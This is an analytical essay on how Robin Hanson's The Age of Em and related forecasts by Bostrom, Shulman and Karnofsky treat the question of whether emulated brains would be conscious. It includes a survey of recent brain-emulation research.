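# Assumptions about consciousness in forecasts of economies run by brain emulations

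## What is an em economy, and why ask whether its workers are conscious?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would model a particular brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce how that brain responds to inputs. Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. A few writers have nonetheless tried to work out what would follow if someone did, and probably the fullest attempt is the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson calls a running emulation an "em". He assumes that ems become cheap to make, then applies standard results from economics and other sciences to describe an em economy, in which ems do most of the work. Most of the book is about how ems behave, including what they earn, how fast they run, where they live, and how they organise firms and clans. Whether an em experiences anything while doing all this is a separate and important question.

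### Porting a brain

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explained the idea to the science writer John Horgan by comparing it to moving a program from an old computer to a new one. One approach is to watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new program that behaves as the old one seems to. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one so that the original program can run on it. The emulator's programmer has to understand the old machine well but doesn't need to know how the program works. Making an em applies this second approach to a person.

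Hanson made the argument before the book, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). The first step is to divide the brain into small units, such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells, each with few ways of interacting and few internal states. The second is to find a model, for each kind of unit, of how its state changes with its inputs. The last is to take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and assemble the models in the same pattern. If each unit model is good enough, the whole should respond to given inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain, even if it misses some details. Hanson expected good enough models to exist on the grounds that physics is finite and local and that brain states survive small disturbances, but he allowed that the models might be hard to find.

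Emulating a brain takes computers that are fast and cheap, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each type of brain cell processes signals. Hanson told Horgan that none of these is good enough yet, but that all three probably will be "within roughly a century".

Engineers can copy an em, run it faster or slower, and make a limited set of tweaks, but Hanson assumes that they cannot usefully reorganise it, because they have ported the brain without understanding it. Ems therefore keep human desires and habits, and the rest of the forecast relies on this to apply what social scientists know about humans. Hanson also assumes that other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive, since otherwise there would be no long period of high demand for em labour. That assumption looked safer in 2016 than it does now. Hanson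 presents the forecast as conditional. He told Horgan that the scenario may not happen, and that any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves a book.

### The scenario in numbers

Copying drives down wages in an em economy. In Hanson's 1994 essay, an emulated contract lawyer agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. The copy can reason the same way, and so can its copies, until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest that any of them will accept. A few ems who think like this are enough to lower the wage this far, because each can be copied as fast as factories can make the hardware. A large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of one person.

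Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities, once about 1,000 scanned humans have ems competing for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful tweaks. Ems at that wage need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, but they work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, as measured by their own mental processing.

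All the copies of one original human form a clan, and most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans. The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so that one calendar day gives it some 2.7 years of subjective time. Hardware cost rises in proportion to speed over a very wide range. These are round numbers, and Hanson says that he chose his parameters to be either the most likely values or simple ones that make the analysis easier, so 1,000 clans is best taken as an order of magnitude. (To Horgan he spoke of copies descended from "a few hundred" humans.)

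Spurs do most of the work. A spur is a copy that an em makes, typically at the start of a working day, to do one short task and then end or retire. Many spur tasks last a subjective hour, which is 3.6 seconds of real time at the typical em speed. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because nobody has to pay for their rest and leisure, though the chance to learn from the task is wasted. The ordinary worker is therefore a copy that remembers a whole human life and has an hour or a day left to run.

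Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, whereas the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book. He expects this mainly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make other capital, while today the supply of people lags behind the supply of machines. He estimates the doubling time in two ways, from the time present-day factories would need to duplicate their own mass and from the historical trend in growth rates from foraging to farming to industry. He expects the whole era to last a year or two before something else replaces it. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000 times in one year and nearly 17 million times in two. For a typical em, the era would last one or two thousand years.

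In an em economy, biological humans cannot earn wages in competition with ems, so they live on what they own, much as retirees do. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks while total wealth rises fast, so Hanson advises anyone who might live to see the transition to hold assets other than the ability to work. The reviewer in Reason expected humans' comfort to be short-lived, because ems would outcompete them in managing wealth too.

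### Emulation research in 2025 and 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, distinguishes simulation from emulation, which people often confuse. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the memory or report that there was none. Hanson's ems are emulations in this sense, and no laboratory has a validated emulation of any animal.

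Of the three technologies, computers are the closest to ready. One group has simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion synapses on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues class work of this kind as a feasibility study. The network uses simple model neurons, and its wiring follows statistics from brain imaging, so it matches a human brain in size but does not copy any particular person's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, and a typical em would have to run roughly 65,000 to 120,000 times faster than the simulation did.

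The largest networks simulated in more detail are smaller. In November 2025 UEC (2025), a university in Tokyo, announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle that worked on the project, told Liz Dueweke that the result "shows the door is open" to much larger models. The model is based on the institute's databases of cell types and connections, so it too represents mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of one particular mouse.

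A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The largest finished one appears to be that of an adult male fruit fly, with 166,700 neurons across the brain and nerve cord, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, a press release of September 2026. It took about four years, as The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reported. The largest human sample at that resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of a brain, and when it was first released, proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Cost is one reason the human sample is so small. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate for a single mouse brain of $200–300 million for the imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the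 tracing. Better software has since cut the cost of correction sharply, though so far only for volumes of about a cubic millimetre.

The cell models are the weakest part, as the fly shows. In 2024 Philip Shiu, also a co-author of the 2025 survey, and colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain in which each neuron accumulates input, fires at a threshold and resets. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, points out that only the wiring and the number of contacts come from the map. Everything else is either another model's prediction or a single value used for every neuron in the brain. For such a crude model, it does surprisingly well. Zanichelli and colleagues credit it with 91% accuracy on 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons stay silent until something stimulates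 them, and it leaves out most of the chemical signalling that changes how real circuits behave. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and extends its proboscis to eat. Some of the press began to write about uploading consciousness.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, gives three to eight years for full emulations of a zebrafish and a fruit fly, and "likely a few decades" for a human. Much of the uncertainty is about what to measure. Researchers do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They also cannot yet infer what a neuron does from its shape and connections, which they will have to do for mammals because no foreseeable method can record every neuron in a working mammalian brain. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating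 a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a recent review, which found that measurement is a harder barrier than computing power for "digital twins", models that stay linked to one living person and change as the person does. An em needs less than a twin because one scan would do, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, but researchers would still have to work out function from structure.

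If cell models are the last piece, Hanson thinks a breakthrough in them would bring an abrupt transition that few people anticipated. He thinks slow progress in computers would instead give everyone a long warning.

Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their scope, which is reasonable for a technical survey because every test they describe compares activity or behaviour with a biological reference. Asking whether the finished model would feel anything requires different tools and four terms.

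### Consciousness, functionalism, substrate, zombies

A thing is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has experience, or, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that thing. A toothache feels like something, and so does the boredom of a long audit. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence and from the ability to talk about one's own states. A spur could finish the audit and complain about it, and we still wouldn't know whether it had felt bored.

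Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state bodily damage tends to cause and which in turn causes wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. A good emulation has states that play all of those roles, so on this view it feels pain. The philosopher David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about ems through organisational invariance, his principle that systems with the same fine-grained causal pattern have the same kind of experience.

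The substrate of a process is the physical material and layout in which it runs. A human mind runs on neurons and their chemistry, while an em would probably run on digital chips. Functionalists hold that changing the substrate makes no difference to the mind as long as the functional roles stay the same. Others think the substrate is decisive, including proponents of integrated information theory, who locate consciousness in the causal structure of the hardware and conclude that ems on ordinary digital computers would feel nothing.

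A philosophical zombie behaves exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. In the usual thought experiment the zombie is also a physical duplicate of a human, and many philosophers doubt that such a thing is possible. An em without experience would be a less extreme case, because an em is made of different material from its original. Someone can therefore reject the first kind of zombie as incoherent and still worry about the second. Asking the em would not help, since its original would have claimed to be conscious and the em answers as the original would. Hanson wrote in 1994 that an upload "must act just as if it feels", and that many people will therefore believe that it does.

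Whether ems are conscious determines whether the forecast describes a vast population of people, most of whom exist for an hour or a day, or a large set of machines that experience nothing.

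## What does Hanson say about whether ems feel anything?

Hanson has been writing about ems since 1994 but has said very little about whether they feel anything. In his talks he mentions the question, calls it fascinating and moves on. Yet the ems in his forecasts enjoy their leisure, dread torture and like their jobs, and he counts their happiness in favour of their world. Reviewers have sometimes failed to distinguish between what he declines to discuss, what his descriptions assume and what he claims about consciousness.

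### Two sentences in 1994

Hanson addressed whether uploads feel anything in two sentences of *If Uploads Come First*. He granted that some people will doubt that a brain model would "feel" the same on the inside, or feel anything at all. He replied that it must act as if it feels, and that many people will therefore believe it does. That last claim is a prediction about public opinion, and it would be just as good a prediction if no upload ever felt anything. Hanson did not say that the believers would be right.

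The rest of the essay reads as if uploads would be conscious. Hanson warns that a torturer could work on an upload without leaving any physical evidence, and that pirates who stole one copy might torture millions more copies into slavery. He considers whether investors might use torture to change uploads' values, rerunning each experiment from the same starting point, and adds that of course he does not advocate it. The disclaimer would be odd if he thought the torture could hurt nobody. He also tells readers that by uploading and then resisting copying they could become "effectively immortal", and suggests that anyone who wants to be among the few highly copied uploads should consider whether their values and skills fit. Hardly anyone would want this kind of immortality if the upload felt nothing.

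The phrase "worth living", which recurs in Hanson's work on ems, is harder to interpret. In the essay it is the contract lawyer's test for agreeing to a copy, and Hanson explains it as "better to have existed than not". He also argues that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the uploads' point of view, because their decision to copy themselves indicates that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. Economists often treat people's choices this way, as evidence of what is good for them. Among humans this inference sometimes fails because people choose badly. With uploads it could also fail because an upload would make its original's choices whether or not it felt anything. So an upload's judgment that its life is worth living, in this sense, doesn't tell us whether that life feels like anything.

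The physicist Roger Penrose suggested in *The Emperor's New Mind* that quantum gravity may play an important role in the brain, and people often raise this as an objection to conscious machines. Hanson addresses it because it bears on whether uploads would work. In a footnote to his claim that good enough models of brain units must exist, he calls it "extremely unlikely". If Penrose were right, a conventional computer model might not behave like the brain at all, in which case there would be no uploads. Hanson has no comparable footnote on the possibility that uploads would behave as intended but feel nothing.

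### Setting the question aside

By 2012 Hanson's standard practice was to set the question of consciousness aside. His *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), a talk at a conference on future technology called the Singularity Summit, opens with a list of questions he will not discuss: whether an emulation would really be you, whether it would be conscious, and whether and when anyone could build one. A few minutes later he says we can predict more about emulations than about robots in general because emulations remember being human, "they feel human", and they fall in love, argue and gossip. "Feel human" could mean that ems have human feelings or that they think of themselves as human. His argument works with either meaning because it only requires ems to behave like humans.

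Later in the same talk, Hanson said that humans may not think of ems as conscious, "but that hardly matters", because his subject was the ems and their world. This seems right for the settled em economy, where ems run nearly everything and the opinions of retired humans have little effect on how ems live. It is less obviously right for the transition, when humans would still write the laws. In 1994 Hanson himself worried that voters would react badly to competition from "machine-people" and might ban uploading. He also told the 2012 audience that they didn't have to feel too sorry for ems, who would spend most of their leisure in a comfortable virtual reality. But whether anyone should feel sorry for an em depends on whether ems feel anything, which he had just declined to discuss. He added that frequent endings might be stressful for ems, so it might be convenient to retire them at a slow,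 cheap speed instead.

Hanson was more careful in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, a 2014 io9 interview. He said an em with artificial eyes, ears and hands would match its original at talking, working, and arguing that it is conscious and deserves moral consideration. An em with no experience would argue just as well, so the remark holds whether or not ems are conscious. Elsewhere in the interview he is less guarded, saying that em minds become fragile after a few subjective centuries and have to retire, but "frail minds can still enjoy life".

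In the same year he contributed a chapter, "What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?", to a collection of essays on uploading. The title recalls Nagel's phrase about consciousness, but the section headings are about the ems' culture, identity, inequality, wars and clans.

In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that people who discuss emulation usually ask whether it is possible, whether the result would be conscious or "just an empty machine", and whether a copy of a person would be the same person. He called these questions fascinating but said he would ignore them because people have neglected the question of what would actually happen.

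He gave the same reason in 2018, in Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The host, Byron Reese, said that nobody can even phrase a scientific question about how matter comes to have subjective experience, and asked how this fits with the belief that we could build mechanical people. Hanson answered that his "key assumption" is that a model with the same signals going in and out as a brain will eventually be possible. His answer addresses whether an emulation would work, but not whether it would experience anything. Hanson added that he can estimate how capable and how expensive ems would be without answering philosophical questions, and that somebody should sometimes talk about something other than philosophy.

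### Em life as Hanson describes it

In his summary of the book's chapter on assumptions, Hanson defines an em as an artificial signal-processing device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular human brain. The definition does not mention experience, so a device with the right signals but no inner life would satisfy it. The chapter has sections on brains, emulations, complexity and artificial intelligence, but none on consciousness.

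His summaries of the chapters on daily life describe ems in ordinary human terms. They spend their leisure in virtual realities of "spectacular comfort, beauty, and artistry". Most of them fear "mind-theft", in which a thief copies an em to torture it, enslave it or learn its secrets. They sometimes agree to enter simulations that they can't tell from reality while inside. In the talk about the book, Hanson asked his listeners to imagine a virtual scene where they could hear gulls and feel wind on their skin. He said an em could be in the same scene, "feeling that wind", while it really sat on racks of hardware in a vast city. A reader who doubts that ems are conscious could replace "feeling" with "responding to" and still follow the forecast.

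According to Hanson's summary, ems see a copy that ends after a short task (a "spur") as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and they do not call its end death. In the talk, he compared this to taking a drug at the start of a party that will stop you from remembering any of it. Towards the end of the party, you could tell yourself that tomorrow's person is somebody else and you are about to die, or that tomorrow's person is you without the memory of the party. A spur has the same two options. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because a competitive world selects for people who can get along with it.

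He had used a similar comparison in 1994, with someone too drunk to remember what happened at a party. In both versions he predicts which belief will spread and leaves open whether it is true, as he did with the belief that uploads feel. But the comparison relies on our being sure that people at parties are conscious, which is how we know that the person experienced the evening she has forgotten. If spurs are not conscious, a spur that ends has lost nothing that it could have remembered, and the choice between the two attitudes hardly matters to it.

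Ems' memories can also mislead anyone who wants to know how ems are doing. Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. In fact, a thousand copies of him set out each morning, each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. Together they do 2,000 hours of plumbing for each day of leisure he remembers, so he is working more than 99% of the time. When an audience member asked about this, Hanson said that the plumber is "misremembering", and later that ems are "kind of fooling themselves", though they would know the truth if asked.

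Hanson thinks ems probably like the work anyway, because the most productive people today tend to be workaholics absorbed in their jobs. He also compared ems to the subsistence farmers of a thousand years ago. The farmers who could not bear that life "didn't last very long", and everyone else found a way to get along. This is a good reason to expect ems to accept their lives, but a weaker reason to think those lives are good, since selection would favour acceptance whether or not they are. An em's report that its life is pleasant would therefore be hard to interpret even if we knew the em was conscious.

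### Evaluation and quality of life

The book's late chapter "Choices" has sections headed "Evaluation" and "Quality of Life". In his summary of that chapter, Hanson writes that people usually evaluate distant futures by how warm and moral the residents are, and he thinks the em world does well by this standard. He thinks it also does well by a utilitarian standard, the number of creatures who "find their lives worth living", on the grounds that productive people are happier.

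The reasoning seems to be that competition fills the em world with copies of the most productive humans, and productive humans today are happier than other people, so ems should be happier than typical humans. There would also be vast numbers of them, and a utilitarian, who judges an outcome by the wellbeing in it, would place great value on so many fairly happy creatures.

The link between productivity and happiness was observed in biological humans, who are conscious. Ems copied from cheerful people would act cheerfully, say they were happy, and answer a psychologist's questionnaire as their originals would. That may be all Hanson means by "find their lives worth living", since the contract lawyer's copy finds its life worth living in much the same sense. But a utilitarian wants to know whether the ems are happy, not just whether they would say so. Hanson's other standard depends less on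 what ems feel, because people judge warmth and morality largely by conduct. Even so, a reader might think less of an em's kindness after learning that the em felt nothing.

The description on the book's website ends with a stronger claim: "To most ems, it seems good to be an em." The natural reading is that there is something it is like to be an em. Hanson also asks critics to try hard to see the em world from its residents' point of view before they disown these descendants. If ems are not conscious, they have no point of view in Nagel's sense, so critics could not do as Hanson asks.

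At the end of his talk, Hanson listed what might count for and against the em world. For it, he listed a life in virtual reality without pain, hunger, disease or grime; bodies that are always beautiful; less fear of death; bigger cities; more spending on art and music; a world that changes more slowly from the ems' point of view; and "a vast population of them who find their lives worth living". Against it, he listed subsistence wages, the many copies that end or retire after a short time, a class system based on speed, larger and more bureaucratic firms, and less nature and democracy. He did not mention the chance that ems feel nothing, in which case most of the first list and part of the second would no longer count.

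Hanson's warning to readers of the book has the same gap. He says he is breaking a taboo by assuming that society will fail to prevent outcomes that many people find lamentable. His examples, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the economics site Econlib (2016), are all losses to biological humans: robots dominating the world, ordinary humans being sidelined, and humans losing their ability to earn wages.

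Hanson denies that he is passing judgment. In "Age of Em Paperback", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that many readers are disappointed that he doesn't say more directly whether he loves or hates the em world. He fears that if he did, critics could dismiss his analysis as biased towards the conclusions he wanted. He also sees little need to, because every audience at his more than 100 talks brought up questions of value. His denial seems to conflict with the statement that the em world does well by utilitarian criteria. Perhaps he means only to report how that world scores on standards that other people use, without endorsing any. Even so, scoring it by utilitarian criteria assumes that ems have some welfare to measure.

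The post is about the revised 2018 paperback, which has 18% more text and 42% more citations than the first edition. Hanson's list of new sections begins with "Anthropomorphize", "Motivation", "Slavery" and "Foom" (a nickname for a sudden explosion in an AI's abilities). None of these titles refers to consciousness.

### "Nothing to learn"

Hanson has explained elsewhere why he doesn't try to answer the question. When some readers complained that he had left consciousness off a list of big questions, he replied in *We Will Never Learn More On Consciousness*, on Overcoming Bias, that there is nothing to learn. His argument concerns zombies, which are physically identical to real people but feel nothing. If feeling has no influence on behaviour, zombies will insist, passionately and articulately, that they are not zombies, and no one could tell otherwise by observing what they do.

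A shorter version appears in a comment under a 2016 review of the book on the blog Computational Complexity. The comment is evidently Hanson's, since the next commenter treats it as his. He writes that unless consciousness involves new physics, we will never know more than we know now about which physical systems are "really" conscious, and will learn only which systems can act as if they think they are conscious. He has also told an interviewer that there is no way to tell whether computers are conscious.

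This is one of Hanson's few claims about consciousness itself, and it is about what we can know. It reasonably justifies leaving consciousness out of the forecast, because if feeling makes no difference to behaviour, a forecast of behaviour loses nothing by ignoring it. But it doesn't justify counting ems' happiness as a point in favour of their world. Someone who thinks we can never find out whether ems feel anything ought to say that their lives would add a great deal of value if they do and may add none if they don't.

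The argument is also weaker for ems than for zombies. By stipulation, a zombie and a person have the same physical brain, so no physical theory could tell them apart. An em has the same pattern of signals as its original but differs physically in almost every other way, so a theory that ties consciousness to a particular physical feature could imply that only one of them is conscious. Researchers could at least check such a theory against what happens in human brains during sleep or anaesthesia. Hanson could reply that the signals and the physical features occur together in human brains, so experiments on humans will not show which of them matters when a system has one without the other. The strength of this reply depends on the theory.

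Hanson has a view on whether ems would be conscious, even though he says we will never learn more about the question. In his 2009 dispute with Caplan, who quotes him on Econlib, he wrote that we are "pretty sure" that the signals brain cells send each other are all that is going on in a person's head. On that view, an em that reproduces the signals leaves nothing out. So Hanson probably believes that ems would be conscious and that no evidence will ever convince people who doubt it.

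### How reviewers read him

Some reviewers took conscious ems for granted. *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a review by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, says Hanson expects that ems "will think and feel just as we would" because they are emulations of humans. Hanson came close to this in 2012 when he said "they feel human", but his definition of an em doesn't include feeling. The science fiction writer David Brin, in an endorsement on the cover of Hanson's book, writes that our emulated heirs will still have "ambitions, triumphs and thwarted desires". The reviewer for Reason described the premise as uploading "human minds".

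In his review on Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow defines an em as a computerised version of a human brain's processes "including consciousness", along with its wants, desires and faults. He doubts that anyone will make one, and thinks we are more likely to have em-like machines that can do a number of human tasks without any true consciousness. His disagreement with Hanson is partly about words, because by Hanson's definition a machine that reproduced a whole brain's signals would be an em with or without consciousness.

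Fortnow's more fundamental worry is that, if consciousness requires quantum entanglement, nobody could copy an em without destroying the original. An economy without copying would have no spurs or clans, and wages would not fall as Hanson describes. Like Penrose's suggestion, this objection concerns what ems could do, so Hanson would have to answer it even if he made no claims about experience.

Fortnow also questioned whether emulated humans would accept a short working life followed by a long, slow retirement, since humans might not want that. Hanson replied that he had not assumed ems are especially rational, and that a culture can pressure people into finding ways to be okay with what it needs from them.

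A few readers pointed out the assumption. Lorimer (2016), in *books in brief*, a set of short notices in the magazine Network Review, identified an "underlying assumption that brain equals mind", especially in terms of signals, and thought that some readers might stop there. The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, guessed that much of the debate would instead be about whether brain emulation is feasible. Caplan, writing on Econlib in August 2016, complained that Hanson "tries to sidestep" the question of consciousness even though any evaluation of the em world depends on it.

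## How do other forecasters of emulated populations treat the question?

Caplan's complaint that Hanson sidesteps consciousness would also apply to several other writers on emulated populations. One deals with the question in half a sentence, while others assume an answer in a footnote or argue for one. Some wonder whether a faithful copy of a brain would feel anything. Others assume it would, but worry that competition would soon replace the faithful copies with something that feels nothing.

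### A level of its own

In 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, held a workshop on how to emulate a brain. Hanson took part. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008) turned the results into a technical roadmap. The workshop had left out theory of mind, identity and ethics, on the grounds that a better understanding of the brain would help with all of them. The roadmap nevertheless lists experience among its criteria for success.

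Level 1 is an inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan, and level 2 is a database that combines them. At level 3 the model shows brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep. At level 4 it has the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, and at level 5 it matches one particular brain more closely than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Level 6 has three parts. An emulation meets 6a if it can fill a social role, for example by doing everything some human job requires. It meets 6b, "mind emulation", if it has subjective experience of the same kind that the original brain would have had, and 6c if it is a continuation of the original person.

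Meeting 6a would be enough for an employer or an economist forecasting wages, but whether the em minds the work depends on 6b. Sandberg and Bostrom write that it is not obvious how these criteria relate to one another, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would help meet them, and they examine only levels 1 to 5. They report that most of the workshop's participants expected emulation to need something between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. That estimate is about reproducing function, and the participants had not been asked how much detail experience needs.

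They think everything up to and including level 6a needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Level 6b needs multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state can occur in physically different systems. They think enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for this thesis. Shores (2011, Journal of Evolution and Technology) similarly hopes that the reasons emulation succeeds or fails will give philosophers data about mind and selfhood.

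That seems right for memory and reasoning, because an em that remembers and reasons shows that a computer can do both. It is much more doubtful for experience, since a successful em would claim to be conscious whether or not it was. Failure might teach us more, because if a careful emulation kept going wrong, we would have some reason to think the brain does something a computer can't, or that its behaviour depends on finer detail than the model included.

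Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest a fallback. If mental facts depend on physical facts, then a fine enough emulation should meet some or all of the other criteria, and a quantum simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly do so even if quantum theories of mind are correct. But the dependence of the mental on the physical only guarantees that a physical duplicate of a brain has the same mind. A simulation of every particle is not a physical duplicate, since it consists of changing voltages in a computer. To get from one to the other we need the further premise that the simulated pattern is what matters, and this is what opponents of conscious ems deny. (Sandberg and Bostrom mention a one-to-one material copy too, and for that case the argument works.)

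### "Regardless of whether"

Two years later, Carl Shulman cited the roadmap as evidence that emulation might be feasible by mid-century in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute. His argument requires only 6a. He writes that emulations similar enough to us in function could do almost any cognitive task, "regardless of whether we consider such systems to possess mental states".

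A superorganism, in Shulman's sense, is a group of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an em's state when it is most rested and focused, then start a spur from that state for each short task. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also test ways of teaching, or changes to the emulation software, on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. To keep members loyal, it could delete them before their values drifted. Ems who cared about their own survival would refuse all this. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid those ems for hardware.

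Shulman's forecast does not depend on whether ems feel anything. He expects ems to accept deletion because of their views about personal survival or their devotion to a cause, much as a soldier might accept death, and an em without experience would act on the same views. But the moral assessment of the forecast does depend on whether ems are conscious. Shulman expects most changes to the software to leave ems impaired or mentally ill, and he discusses deleting these ems to free computing power. If ems are conscious, this research programme might be among the worst things in the scenario.

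Shulman returns to conscious experience near the end of the paper, when discussing threats to humanity's long-term future. He cites Bostrom's 2004 warning that unrestrained competition among emulations could remove most of what humans value, including happiness, humour and conscious experience, and adds an explanation of how this could happen. If ems that fall behind can't earn enough to subsist, they have to adopt any change that raises productivity, even one that risks insanity or a change of values. Eventually the population may be one that earlier humans and ems would have thought worthless. This warning assumes that early ems are conscious, though the productivity argument works whether or not they are. It also relaxes Hanson's assumption that engineers can make only limited tweaks to an em.

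### The uninhabited society

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter about a world with many competing digital minds. The section "Unconscious outsourcers?" describes minds that hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because this uses fewer resources. If human minds are not an efficient way to package mental work, competition could break them up until no remaining part can have experiences. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagines "a Disneyland with no children", a technologically advanced society full of intricate and intelligent structures "which nevertheless lacks any type of being that is conscious".

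Bostrom thinks that faithful emulations would be conscious. He wrote in 2003 that silicon processors could in principle support experience as well as neurons do. But he worries that ems, or whatever follows them, would stop resembling human minds. Functionalism doesn't remove this worry and may strengthen it. If experience depends on how a mind is organised, then reorganising minds to save money could destroy it, and someone who looked only at output wouldn't notice.

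The danger is smaller in Hanson's scenario because he assumes that ems remain much like the humans they came from for the year or two that the era lasts. That assumption doesn't cover whatever comes after the era. Someone who thinks that digital computers can't support experience at all would conclude that no em was ever conscious.

### Arguing for it

Holden Karnofsky is the first of these forecasters to argue at length that emulated people would be conscious. In 2021, while helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, he published a series of essays on whether this could be the most important century in history. The third, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, presents "digital people" as a technology that could be key to the transition from an Earth-bound civilisation to a stable, galaxy-wide one. A companion piece, *Digital People FAQ*, answers basic questions and describes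 digital people as extremely detailed and realistic computer simulations of specific people. Much of the economics, in which digital workers make the computers that run more digital workers, will be familiar from Hanson.

He claims that a sufficiently detailed and accurate simulation of a person would be just as conscious as the person, and for the same reasons. He supports this with a version of Chalmers's thought experiment in which digital parts gradually replace a person's neurons. He also argues, roughly, that a simulated person would have the same grounds we have for thinking themselves conscious. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *digital person*, he concludes that digital people would have the same moral standing as humans.

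The philosopher Robert Long replied to him in *Digital people* (2022). Long responds to the replacement argument with the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that the brain's chemical and biological details are essential to what it does, so silicon parts could not simply take over. Long also doubts that a future with many digital minds would be full of humanlike ones. This doubt is unrelated to substrate and is closer to Bostrom's worry.

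Much of Karnofsky's forecast doesn't depend on his arguments that digital people would be conscious. He allows in a footnote that reproducing only a brain's inputs and outputs might not be enough for consciousness, though he guesses that it would be, and he says the effects on productivity and social science would follow either way. He also imagines a future in which moral value and ability are completely separate, with capable AIs that feel nothing alongside conscious digital beings that have few skills. He thinks most of what he says about digital people would still apply, since we could think of a digital person as a team made up of both. That is enough for a forecast of how much such a world could produce and how much value it could contain. But Karnofsky also pictures digital people living recognisably human lives, which requires individuals who both do the work and feel what it is like.

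### Resources for minds that may feel nothing

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss what humans would owe to digital minds. They assume in a footnote that AI with a suitable design could be conscious, and note that some accounts of moral status don't require consciousness. The paper focuses on "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more wellbeing from the same resources than humans can. Hanson gives ems several of the features that would make a digital mind a super-beneficiary, including cheap copying, low living costs and high speed.

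Shulman and Bostrom think that if the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, this would be a powerful argument for giving scarce energy to the digital minds, who would get 120 months of life for the human's one. If a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they count the subjective years. They also discuss minds that are essentially spurs, though they don't use that term. These minds are psychologically mature and could live for a long time, but are soon deleted to make room for a more productive version. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, such minds might have an especially strong claim to resources.

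All of this is persuasive if digital minds have wellbeing. Wellbeing requires experience if it is pleasure, but Shulman and Bostrom think it may not if it is getting what one wants. We can attribute preferences to any system whose goal-directed behaviour they help to explain, without "controversial assumptions about machine consciousness". An em that felt nothing would still want things in this sense. Some philosophers count only preferences that come with other psychological features, such as a disposition to smile or to feel stressed, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could probably meet such requirements. That is easy to accept for smiling, but feeling stressed requires consciousness unless "feeling" here means only a change in behaviour.

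The paper's compromise gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because the economy would be so much richer. Shulman and Bostrom recommend it partly as a hedge against moral error, but it is a poor hedge against error about consciousness, because if only experience matters and the super-beneficiaries have none, 99.99% of the world's resources would benefit no one.

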